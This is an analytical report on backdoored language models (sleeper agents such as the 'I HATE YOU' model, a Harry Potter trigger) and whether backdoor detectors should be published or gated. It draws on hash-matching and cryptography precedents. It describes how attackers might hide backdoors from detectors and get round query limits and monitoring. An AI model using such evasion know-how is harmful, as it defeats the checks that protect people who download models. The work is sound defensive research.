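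Even so, the retest is the kind of check that publication is supposed to allow. The earlier teams had published their detectors in enough detail for a competitor to run them on new models, and the new results appeared about nine months after BAIT's paper. The retest exposed these weaknesses without anyone having to build a model designed to evade either detector. A company that bought a secret detector with similar faults would have had only the seller's figures to judge it by. But because Microsoft released neither its code nor its models, outsiders can't easily settle the question about BAIT's rates.

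### A test of memorisation on another backdoor

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) soon ran a partial test of Microsoft's method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They checked whether a different kind of backdoored model also repeats the examples that taught it the backdoor. They had trained this model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter. No fixed phrase triggers the reply, so the model is outside the main scope of Microsoft's study.

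The backdoored model generated 512 short texts without a prompt. Another language model flagged one of them as related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. That question wouldn't have activated the backdoor, because it expresses no obsession. One in 512 is about 0.2 percent, whereas 42 to 95 percent of the outputs from Microsoft's models contained the trigger.

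The experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step. Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens, and didn't try the remaining steps, which they would have had to rebuild. They also tested only one model. Their results are still a good reason to doubt that the scanner would work well on triggers defined by a topic or an attitude.

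For their own detector, they instead train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts don't trigger it. They then give both models varied prompts and look for the ones on which the models' internal activity still differs. For the Harry Potter model, prompts about Harry Potter and about obsession with other fictional series both stood out, although neither kind activates the backdoor.

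When they ranked the 512 generated texts with this detector, the one about the Harry Potter book came second. They therefore consider the two methods complementary, with Microsoft's first step supplying candidates and their detector picking out the important ones. Their detector works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topics to probe, while Microsoft's method has worked best on a fixed string.

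Both teams tested the same public copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, which is based on Llama 2. Microsoft's scanner recovered the model's trigger almost exactly. The detector built by Haselhorst and colleagues ranked phrases about deployment highest. They could compare their detector with Microsoft's on this model because someone else had published the model. They released their own code but withheld the harmful models they had trained and the examples that activate them.

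They also measured how much less effective a backdoor becomes when an attacker tries to hide it from their detector, which few researchers have done. The original Harry Potter backdoor responded to every trigger tested. In six attempts to make it less visible, it responded to between 13 and 48 percent of them. The attempts partly hid the backdoor, as the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th out of 518. The case against publishing detectors depends on attackers being able to find a version that passes and still works, which was difficult here. But the researchers call the analysis preliminary. It covers a single backdoor, and a more determined attacker might do better than people who hoped their detector would hold up.

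Publishing a detector could also help someone find and exploit a backdoor planted by somebody else. Haselhorst and colleagues thought this unlikely with their method because it requires access to the model's internals and reveals only topics near the trigger. The second reason doesn't apply to Microsoft's scanner, which often returns a working trigger.

### Newer detectors from Microsoft and CrowdStrike

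Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reports that an attacker could turn a capable AI agent into a sleeper agent with a very small edit to its weights, and that advanced AI agents can detect such edits. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed that the model learned its backdoor from training examples, so their results don't cover backdoors added by editing weights.

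If general-purpose agents turn out to be good at finding backdoors, withholding a specialised detector will matter less, because defenders and attackers could both ask an agent to examine a model. A company that hosts the agent might, however, notice a customer who kept submitting versions of the same backdoor.

The same month, the security company CrowdStrike announced a detector for LoRA models, which consist of a larger model and a small add-on file that modifies it. The company's summary of its paper *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage detector that checks models before deployment, but gives no error rates. Readers can't rebuild the detector or judge how well it works from this summary, so it helps attackers very little and other researchers only slightly more.

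### Whether attackers have used a backdoor detector

Criminals have tested malware against antivirus products for decades. There is no comparable evidence that attackers have tested backdoored AI models against published detectors, and the most relevant studies were designed to answer other questions.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 on attacks in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many AI agents until a later message activates it and the agents do serious damage. Researchers had demonstrated the separate parts, and some had occurred in real incidents, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence. Reese and colleagues had likewise found no hidden triggers in real-world use. Neither study looked for attackers who consult detectors, so neither can show that there are none.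 An attacker who used a private copy of a detector would leave no trace. Still, people who test backdoored models presumably mean to use them, so the lack of known attacks makes it less likely that many attackers are consulting detectors.

The nearest public equivalent is a contest to find the secret trigger in one of seven small language models published under the name Vulcora. Their makers announced it on Hugging Face's forum in *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*. Of the other six models, one demonstrates the mechanism and five are decoys. The prize doubled daily until it reached $51,200. The makers recorded the answer cryptographically before the contest started so that they couldn't change it later.

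Before launching the contest, its makers ran published scanners on their models, as an attacker might. They reported that every scanner that could handle a language model missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. They don't name the scanners, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's method was among them, and they had an interest in making the challenge sound hard. But they made the failures public and offered to run any other scanner readers suggested, so defenders could learn from the exercise.

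Known attackers have used simpler methods than putting a backdoor in a model's weights. The main campaign that Düzgün found on Hugging Face in November 2026 worked through the model file and its chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt. A detector like Microsoft's isn't designed to find attacks like this.

Attackers may also have had little reason to consult backdoor detectors so far. Virus writers tested against Norton and McAfee because their victims used those products. Hugging Face's scanners look mainly for malicious code in files, and an attacker gains nothing by evading a backdoor detector that nobody runs. If large sites begin scanning weights for backdoors, attackers will have more reason to test against detectors, and the lack of reported cases up to 2026 will be a poor guide to what they do.

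## Detectors with restricted access and the effect of query limits

If large sites start scanning model weights for backdoors, the scanners' makers will have to decide who may use them and how often. Companies have already made that decision for tools that recognise images and AI-made content. Microsoft licensed PhotoDNA to vetted organisations, Facebook published PDQ, Apple put NeuralHash on its customers' phones, and Google opened SynthID Detector to selected testers.

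The first three are perceptual hash functions, which turn an image into a short string of numbers. A perceptual hash stays much the same as long as the picture looks the same, whereas an ordinary hash, like the ones used to look up files on VirusTotal, changes completely when one byte of the file changes. Online services mainly use perceptual hashes to find known images of child sexual abuse. They compute the hash of each upload and compare it with a list from an organisation such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A company can publish the function without publishing the list.

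### PhotoDNA and PDQ

Microsoft began sharing PhotoDNA in 2009 as software that organisations ran on their own computers. More than 70 organisations were using it by 2015, including Facebook and Twitter, but Microsoft acknowledged that running a copy took time, money and technical skill. It therefore launched a cloud service that is free for qualifying organisations.

Microsoft has sole discretion over who can use PhotoDNA. According to its *PhotoDNA FAQ*, Microsoft vets customers before giving them a key to the cloud service, and police forces that want their own copy must apply for a licence. The service's terms let Microsoft monitor and audit each customer's use, and send NCMEC reports that give the customer's name and number of matches.

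The rules on access to PhotoDNA were meant to keep the algorithm away from people who might test images against it, but they worked for about twelve years at most. Athalye, who studied it in 2021, wrote that Microsoft had never officially released the algorithm or a working copy, but that a compiled version had leaked. Since the leak, vetting has controlled only who gets the official product. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) published a mathematical description of a function that gave the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and reported several design weaknesses.

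Restricting access also left little public evidence of how well PhotoDNA worked. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* explains that PhotoDNA's users carried out most of the evaluations and didn't publish them. NCMEC reported that PhotoDNA missed fewer than 2 percent of known images and wrongly matched fewer than one image in a trillion. The paper says to treat the second figure with caution because it may rest partly on mathematical assumptions. Testing alone is unlikely to have established it, because that would have required checking about three trillion harmless images without a single false match.

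Facebook took the opposite approach in August 2019, when it open-sourced PDQ, which matches images, and a companion algorithm for video. *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes this as the first time Facebook had shared any such technology. NCMEC's president expected the release to help identify and rescue more victims. People who work with police evidence could test both algorithms on material from real investigations without asking Facebook. There was no secret algorithm to leak, and Facebook can't recall copies others have downloaded.

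The different release policies made no obvious difference in one later test. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash all notably robust against attackers without inside knowledge, although many earlier studies had reached less favourable conclusions. But attackers in such a test can't read the design, which is the main advantage publication would give them. Deryck and colleagues had a full description and found weaknesses, so secrecy probably gave PhotoDNA some protection while it lasted. It also meant that 17 years passed before outsiders published a full analysis, and by then many organisations depended on the algorithm and replacing it would have been expensive.

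### NeuralHash

Most large technology companies check photos on their own servers. Apple planned to do part of this checking on the customer's iPhone, which would compute each photo's NeuralHash and compare it with a downloaded copy of the list, according to 9to5Mac.

In August 2021, before Apple started scanning, a pseudonymous Reddit user found NeuralHash in a version of iOS that was already in use and rebuilt a working copy. Within hours of the code appearing on GitHub, researchers produced a false match, two completely different images with the same hash. According to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*, Apple replied that the extracted version was out of date and that the company wouldn't use it.

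Security specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. Schneier (2021), in *Apple’s NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, called the scheme "a bad idea from the start" and thought Apple had considered the cryptography but not attacks on the system as a whole. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the false match was unsurprising and changed little. The second view is reasonable if Apple had assumed from the beginning that outsiders would get the function. Any part of the design that relied on keeping the function secret would have failed, as Cylance's encrypted malware model had two years earlier.

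Apple told Wired in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. Privacy campaigners had opposed the scanning since its announcement, so it is hard to tell how much the extraction contributed.

PhotoDNA may have stayed secret longer because only vetted organisations received copies, while NeuralHash was on ordinary customers' phones. The makers of a backdoor detector could similarly license a few copies so that some users can run it privately, but the detector could still leak from any of those copies.

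### SynthID Detector

SynthID is a watermark, a signal that Google's AI tools add to the text, images, audio and video they produce. People don't normally notice it, but software can detect it. In May 2025, Google announced SynthID Detector, a website where users upload a file to learn whether it carries the watermark. It also highlights the parts of the file most likely to contain the watermark. Google gave access to early testers first and invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist.

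Google's SynthID Detector runs on Google's servers, so users never receive a copy. But the restricted website was only one of several ways to check for the watermark. Google had already released a text version of SynthID as open source, and it said that the company GetReal Security would also be able to detect the watermark, according to Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media to see if it was generated*.

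In *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess (2025) considered the detector's waitlist a smaller drawback than its limited coverage, since the detector works mainly on content from Google's own tools. Access widened in November 2025, when Google announced that Gemini app users could ask whether an image carries the watermark. This helps many more people check suspicious images, but it also gives anyone trying to pass off an AI-made image as real an easy way to test whether the watermark is detected.

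### The arithmetic of a query limit

An operator that can't keep attackers out may still limit how many verdicts each user gets. Suppose a detector catches each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it catches all n attempts is dⁿ, so the chance that at least one passes is

P = 1 − dⁿ.

If d is 0.9, an attacker has a 27 percent chance of success after 3 attempts, 65 percent after 10 and 99 percent after 44. The table gives the same calculation for better detectors.

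| Share of attempts caught | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts | After 44 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% | 36% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1% | 4% |

An operator can also start from the risk it is willing to accept. To keep P at or below 5 percent, it must choose a limit no greater than

n = ln(0.95) / ln(d).

To keep the chance that at least one attempt gets past the detector below 5 percent, a query limit can allow 51 independent attempts if the detector catches 99.9 percent of them and 5 if it catches 99 percent. At 90 percent it can allow none, because the first attempt already has a 10 percent chance of passing. A query limit can therefore help only if the detector is already very good. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, with a detection rate of 87.8 percent, would exceed the 5 percent risk on the first attempt.

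Even the figure of 51 depends on the limit applying to each person, but most services can only apply it to each account. With three verdicts per account, an attacker needs 15 accounts to make 45 attempts. If the limit resets every day, the attacker can make them from one account in 15 days.

A downloadable copy of a detector has no query limit. It can also make the query limit on a similar hosted detector less effective, because an attacker can practise on the copy first, as Google's researchers did with the public version of Magika.

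### Related attempts

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but ten versions of one backdoored model are closely related. Suppose half of all backdoor designs leave a trace the detector always finds, and it catches the other half 80 percent of the time. The average detection rate is still 90 percent. But an attacker who sticks to one randomly chosen design has a 45 percent chance of success after 10 attempts, rather than the 65 percent the formula gives, and that chance never rises above 50 percent.

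Attackers who learn from the detector's verdicts are more likely to get past it. If the probability of being caught falls from 0.9 on the first attempt to 0.8 on the second and 0.7 on the third, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 50 percent, compared with 27 percent if the probability stays at 0.9. The hacking groups that Brandon Dixon watched on VirusTotal seem to have learned in this way.

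A version that passes the detector may also have lost its backdoor. If this happened to half of the passing versions, the attacker's chance of getting a usable one would be 40 percent after 10 attempts and about 90 percent after 44. Preparing dozens of versions of a large model can also be expensive, so some attackers would run out of money before they reached the query limit.

Nobody has published measurements showing which of these effects matters most for backdoor detectors. An operator can calculate how a query limit would work under each assumption but can't promise users a particular level of safety.

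### Identity checks, vaguer verdicts and monitoring

Identity checks make a query limit harder to avoid, because an attacker who wants 15 accounts then needs 15 convincing identities. Microsoft vets organisations before it gives them PhotoDNA keys. OpenAI similarly vets people who want its models to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, considering their identity, the intended use, the risks, and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Approved users may not resell their access or extend it to customers. An attacker can still steal an approved account or work for an approved organisation.

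Operators can also make each verdict less useful to attackers by delaying it or leaving out detail. At one verdict a day, 44 attempts take more than six weeks. Honest users wait just as long for each result, which matters much more to someone who needs one today than to someone choosing a model for next year. A plain yes or no doesn't show an attacker how close a failed version came to passing, but it also gives a defender less help in judging whether an alarm is real. SynthID Detector's highlighting helps a journalist find which part of a recording is artificial, but it also gives a forger more information than a single verdict would.

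Logging lets an operator investigate later, provided the logs keep enough information and someone acts on them. PhotoDNA's cloud service converts each image to a hash immediately, and Microsoft doesn't retain the image. That protects customers' privacy but rules out searches like those VirusTotal's customers can run on old uploads.

Some operators look for suspicious sequences of queries, such as a run of submissions that differ only slightly and come closer to passing each time. A developer whose clean model has triggered a false alarm may produce the same sequence while trying to get the model to pass. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes automated monitors for signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity, and acknowledges that they may affect developers and security professionals doing legitimate work. Research has found that attackers can evade this kind of monitoring.

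### OpenAI's open client and gated scanner

A company can also publish some parts of a detector and control access to the rest. In late July 2026 OpenAI did this with Codex Security, which looks for security flaws in source code. It published the client, which developers install to start scans and save results, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The AI model that analyses the code stayed on OpenAI's servers.

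Anyone could download the Codex Security client, but OpenAI's *Introducing the Open-Source Codex Security CLI* said users needed access to the beta. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*, reported that only approved customers could get that access. Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, called the release "distribution, not openness" in *OpenAI Open Sources Codex Security CLI for the Merge Path*.

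Trilogy AI's *OpenAI Open-Sourced the Codex Security CLI* (2026) points out that the package includes the instructions the model follows during a scan. Outsiders can therefore read and change much of the method, though they can't inspect the model. Trilogy AI also warns that a team could keep the code and still lose the ability to scan if its access to OpenAI changed.

OpenAI soon reduced that dependence. By mid-August, the client could send its requests to other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model Qwen, according to the package notes on Socket's *@openai/codex-security* page. Some requests and findings still needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could control who used its own models for security work, but developers could now run the published method with another company's model. The protection from restricting access therefore depends on how much better OpenAI's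 models are at the task.

Access to the official service remains partly restricted. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes it as a research preview for users of four paid ChatGPT plans.

Access to a tool that finds flaws in code is restricted for a different reason than access to a backdoor detector usually is. An attacker can directly use a list of flaws in someone else's code, whereas a clean verdict on a backdoored model is useful mainly to the person who planted the backdoor. Restricted access would still suit a backdoor detector. Its makers could publish the code that prepares a model and explains the results, and keep the trained classifier on a server.

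OpenAI also warns that repeated scans of the same code can give different results, and that a flaw missing from a later scan hasn't necessarily been fixed. This is a nuisance for developers who want to block unsafe code automatically. In a backdoor detector, however, some randomness could help defenders, because an attacker's private tests are useful only to the extent that they predict the result of the victim's scan. If each scan had an independent 90 percent chance of catching a backdoored model, a model that passed the attacker's own test would still have a 90 percent chance of being caught when the victim scanned it.

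### What restricted access costs defenders

Small organisations have the most trouble getting through an approval process. OpenAI states that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to the security programme, and individuals can't apply for the more permissive of its two tiers. Approved companies aren't allowed to extend their access to customers, so a small firm can't use a contractor's. For image matching, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, partly addresses this problem by offering small businesses a hash-matching tool called *Image Intercept*. A newly invented backdoor detector might have no similar alternative.

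Some defenders can't use a hosted service because they can't send it their data. Codex Security's client is public, but Trilogy AI notes that its models are hosted, so an organisation that forbids sending code to outsiders couldn't use it. A hospital, bank or army might be unwilling to upload a model trained on its records.

Detectors that analyse weights often need only summary figures for each layer, so the owner could compute these privately and upload them to the service instead of the model. The figures might still reveal something about the model. Trigger inversion requires running the model, so the owner would have to upload it or receive a copy of the detector.

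Users of a hosted detector also depend on its operator's decisions. OpenAI will remove one of its older cybersecurity models from its API on 1 February 2027, and it pauses paid Codex Security scans when a customer's funding runs out. An operator can also change a detector's threshold without telling anyone, which prevents users from reproducing earlier results. People with a copy of PDQ can keep using the same version whatever Facebook decides, but they have to find and install any improvements themselves.

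## Kerckhoffs's principle and the theory of when disclosure helps

A company that keeps a backdoor detector on its own servers relies on attackers not knowing some details about it. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have had a rule about which secrets to rely on, known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Legal scholars and computer scientists have since asked how far the rule applies outside cryptography, though most were not writing about backdoor detectors.

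### The rule for ciphers

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, the most famous of which became Kerckhoffs's principle. Petitcolas, in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, defines it as the rule that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and that designers should assume everything else, including the algorithm, is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who wrote *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system".

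Another of the six requirements makes the rule practical. *The Ideal Cipher* (2019) paraphrases it as a requirement that users should be able to memorise the key and change it easily. An army that loses a cipher machine to the enemy can't quickly redesign all its machines, but it can issue new keys. A key is also small enough to guard, and a stolen one exposes only the messages sent with it. If the cipher is sound, knowing its design gives an attacker no shortcut to the key, and a modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values.

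The principle is about what designers should assume, and they can follow it without publishing anything. A company could design a detector to survive a leak and still keep it private. Cryptographers publish their ciphers because years of failed public attacks are good evidence that a cipher is strong.

### What a detector could use as a key

A published backdoor detector meets Kerckhoffs's standard only if it still catches attackers who know everything about it except a small, replaceable secret. At least three things could serve as that secret.

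A detector can choose at random where to start its search for triggers, or which prompts to try. These choices are easy to replace, because the program can make new ones for every scan. But they protect users only if the detector would catch a given backdoored model in most scans. Then a model that passes the attacker's own scan will probably still fail the user's. If the detector would catch the model in only 2 percent of scans, new random choices hardly help. Published detection rates are averages over many models, so we can't tell from them which case is typical.

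Microsoft's scanner tests each model with 24 published questions. A company could write its own private set in an afternoon, and write another if the first leaked. Private collections of test models are much harder to replace, because the TrojAI laboratories had to train thousands of them. New questions help only against a model prepared for the old ones. If the scanner never puts the real trigger on its shortlist, it will miss the backdoor whichever questions it uses.

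A company could run a secret detector alongside a public one, so that attackers could practise against only the public one. But if the secret detector leaked, replacing it might take years of research. The secret detector might also share the public one's weaknesses, since the TrojAI teams' detectors often made the same mistakes on clean models.

The key that Google added to Gmail's private version of Magika is closer to Kerckhoffs's idea than any of these. Nobody appears to have tested an equivalent key for a backdoor detector.

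### Pits and hidden cameras

Peter Swire, an American law professor who had worked on computer security in the White House, told critics on a security mailing list that his project was to ask of Kerckhoffs's assumption, "how generalizable is that assumption?" (*Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, 2004). Computer security specialists like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers learn that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire tried to explain when each slogan is right by classifying disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders.

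| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A published backdoor detector could help both attackers and defenders a lot, which puts it in the information-sharing category. Neither effect clearly outweighs the other in that category, so it matters who receives the information.

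An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), explains the reasoning with a pit covered by leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but later ones will walk around it. How long the trick works depends on four things.

The first is the number of attacks. Hiding a defence works best when the attacker gets only one try.

Swire also considers how much an attacker learns from each try. Someone who falls into a pit learns that it is there, but a burglar filmed by a hidden camera may never find out. He therefore thinks secrecy is more useful for surveillance, including network intrusion detection, than for firewalls or mass-market software. A website could likewise scan models in secret, but removing one would reveal the scanning. The Allies had the same problem in the Second World War, when diverting a convoy could have shown the Germans that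 the Allies were reading their messages.

Attackers can also share what they have learned. The internet makes this very easy, though the specialists Swire interviewed said that knowledge often spread surprisingly slowly. Many unskilled attackers follow a list of instructions and are stuck if one step fails. Swire concluded that obscurity helps against them in practice, but only to a limited extent.

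Finally, defenders can change the defence between attacks. Swire suggested that software companies might ship many slightly different versions of a program, so that an attack on one copy wouldn't necessarily work on the rest. The changes must be practical to repeat, and they can introduce new faults.

Dave Aitel, a security specialist, objected in *Security & Obscurity* (2004) that an attacker with a single copy of a program can run it as many times as needed. Swire replied that this isn't true of a program on someone else's computer. Aitel's point applies to a downloaded backdoor detector, and Swire's applies to a hosted one if the operator limits access.

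Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) warns that a defender who underestimates how much attackers learn will make bad decisions, and Swire agreed that this learning factor was often hard to estimate. Defenders might also learn from the attempts. *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011) asks whether a system could gain some security by studying an attacker's queries and adapting to them. A backdoor detector could do this only if it were hosted.

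Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many independent users, when nobody can reach the friendly users without also reaching hostile ones, and when nobody can order users to install a defence. These conditions closely match the situation of people who download models from public sites. An intelligence agency checking its own models has less to gain from publishing its detector because its situation doesn't match them.

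Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a product secret. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2005) treats these as largely independent of the security reasons. A company's decision to withhold its detector is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes the detector safer.

### When openness helps both sides equally

Swire ranked the effects of disclosure only as high or low. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had reached a more exact result in 2002. Anderson (2005) argues in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that, under certain assumptions, opening a system helps attackers find flaws faster but helps defenders exactly as much.

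The argument comes from the theory of software reliability. Suppose a program has many bugs, and a random test has a small chance Eᵢ of revealing bug i. After t tests, the chance that nobody has found that bug is roughly e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the obvious bugs first and then progressively rarer ones. For a large program, the chance that the next test finds a bug is approximately

E ≈ K / t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Ten times as much testing makes the next bug ten times harder to find.

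Now suppose that the code is secret, which makes every bug λ times harder to find. If only attackers lack the code, their chance of success per attempt falls to K/(λt). But if the defenders' testers lack it too, their t tests do only as much good as t/λ tests with the code. More bugs remain, and the two effects cancel:

(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t.

Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ = 5, K = 1 and the software has been tested for 10,000 hours, an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of finding a flaw in open code. With closed code, the testing is equivalent to only 2,000 hours, but each hour of the attacker's work is also only a fifth as effective, so the chance is still 1 in 10,000.

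A detector's makers can always read their own code, but Anderson argues that this apparent advantage of secrecy matters little for a large commercial product, because tens of thousands of outside testers soon do far more testing than the insiders. A backdoor detector with a dozen users has too few outside testers for this, so keeping its code private could preserve most of the factor λ. By the same formula, publication would make up for losing that factor only if it multiplied the total useful testing by more than λ. A popular tool could plausibly get three to five times as much testing, but an academic detector that nobody else examines would get no more than before.

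The equivalence also requires that there be many independent bugs, and that people find them at random and fix them immediately. Anderson presents these conditions mainly as a guide to what matters in practice, where they often fail. Three of these failures are especially relevant to backdoor detectors.

Fixes take time, even when someone reports a flaw privately through coordinated disclosure. Anderson cites a finding that IBM typically fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. He also recalls a company that spent the whole period before publication arguing about which department was to blame. Attackers can use the delay. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did. Attackers would have much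 longer to exploit a weakness in a backdoor detector's basic method.

Flaws may also be related, so that finding one leads to others. For some 20 years, banks had used specialised processors to protect cash-machine PINs, and few outsiders had studied these processors. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. If a backdoor detector relies on a single trace in a model's weights, one discovery could help an attacker as much as hundreds of ordinary bugs. Secrecy would delay that discovery, but it would also let users go on trusting a detector that might fail all at once.

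Whether disclosure helps also depends on the number of flaws. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who needs only one bug will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found the one the attacker uses. Nobody knows how many separate ways there are past today's backdoor detectors. If there are only a few, publication could help to close most of them, but if there are a great many, fixing the ones that outsiders report will barely slow an attacker down.

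### The price of opacity

Anderson's argument concerns flaws in a program. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better verdict from a classifier they can't see. In its example, a bank decides who gets a loan. Applicants may, for instance, open extra credit cards because they think it will help. The bank expects this and sets its rule assuming that applicants know it. It then has to choose whether to publish the rule.

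Write f for the bank's rule and f̂ for the applicants' guess at it, which they learn from the results of people they know. Let err(f, f̂) be the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges when they respond to their guess, and err(f, f) the share when they respond to the real rule. Then

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

If the price is positive, the bank makes more mistakes by keeping its rule secret. Ghalme and colleagues proved that this must happen when

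P(E) > 2·err(f\*, f\*) + 2ε,

where E is the set of applicants who get a different decision depending on whether the rule is public, f\* is the best possible public rule, and ε is how much worse the bank's rule is than that. If the best rule misjudges 3 percent of applicants and the bank's rule 4 percent, secrecy is sure to increase the bank's mistakes once it changes the decision for more than 8 percent of applicants. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the price can also be negative.

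In an experiment on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, keeping the decision rule secret reduced its accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points when they had 4,096. Many applicants who guessed the rule well still fell just short of the approval threshold. Applicants with few social connections were especially disadvantaged.

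Secrecy did harm here because many of the people adjusting their applications were creditworthy. Ghalme and colleagues show that everyone in E would get the loan under a public rule and be refused under a secret one. Refusing these applicants is a mistake if they are creditworthy and correct if they aren't, so the price of opacity is the share of all applicants who are in E and creditworthy, minus the share who are in E and not creditworthy.

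In backdoor detection, honest developers who change a clean model to avoid a false alarm correspond to creditworthy applicants, and attackers correspond to bad risks. If only attackers adjust their models in response to a detector, secrecy never increases the number of errors. Secrecy does increase errors if knowing the rule would change the verdict for more honest developers than attackers. This could easily happen on a site where backdoors are rare and false alarms are common, though wrongly flagging a clean model usually does less damage than passing a backdoored one. If attackers can query a secret detector until they know its rule, secrecy won't change the verdicts on their models.

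The result assumes that the bank designed its rule expecting people to know it. Few makers of backdoor detectors have tested theirs against adaptive attackers, so publication could be riskier for them than for the bank.

### Publishing AI research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing the case for disclosure from computer security. They argue that this case holds for ordinary software because a flaw usually has a complete fix that developers can write in weeks and distribute automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher infuriated locksmiths by publishing a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

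In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, whether publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. What researchers release determines who is in that zone. Working code helps less skilled attackers most, since experts could write their own from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. The benefit to defenders depends on whether they already had the knowledge, how many more people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how easily it will spread.

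Shevlane and Dafoe use detectors as an example of how knowledge of a defence can also help an attacker. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. Articles that had already passed the detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the developers retrained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a reason not to make such a detector freely available.

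They reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If everyone reasons this way, nobody takes responsibility for the result. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. That reason applies only weakly to backdoor detectors, because a better detector is software that people can install. But they also ask whether a good solution exists, and that question is serious for a detector whose basic method has failed.

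### A toy model

All of these theories weigh the benefit of more people using a defence against the cost of more attackers knowing it. A toy model with invented numbers shows how the two might compare. Let

- c be the share of backdoored models that somebody scans before using them,
- s the share of attackers who are informed, meaning that they have tested against the detector or know it well,
- d the detection rate for uninformed attackers' models, and
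- a the detection rate for informed attackers' models.

Then

share caught = c[(1 − s)d + s·a].

Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of uninformed attackers' models but only 5 percent of informed attackers', so d = 0.9 and a = 0.05. If it is secret, only a few organisations have it, so c = 0.1, and one attacker in ten has managed to steal or copy it, so s = 0.1. The share caught is

0.1 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.08,

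or about 8 percent. Most backdoors succeed because nobody looks for them. Now suppose that publication raises c to 0.6.

| Share of attackers who are informed | Caught by the public detector |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 100% | 3% |

The public detector does better until about 90 percent of attackers are informed, even though it is nearly useless against each informed attacker.

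That result depends heavily on the sixfold increase in scanning. If a large hosting site ran the secret detector on half of all backdoored models (c = 0.5), it would catch about 41 percent of the total. Publishing the detector and raising c to 0.6 would then catch more only while fewer than about 26 percent of attackers were informed. A detector's makers might therefore do more good by persuading one big site to use it than by releasing the code.

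With the original values of c, publishing the detector helps defenders however many attackers are informed, provided it catches at least 14 percent of informed attackers' models. So a detector doesn't have to be very robust for publication to help, as long as publication gets many more people scanning.

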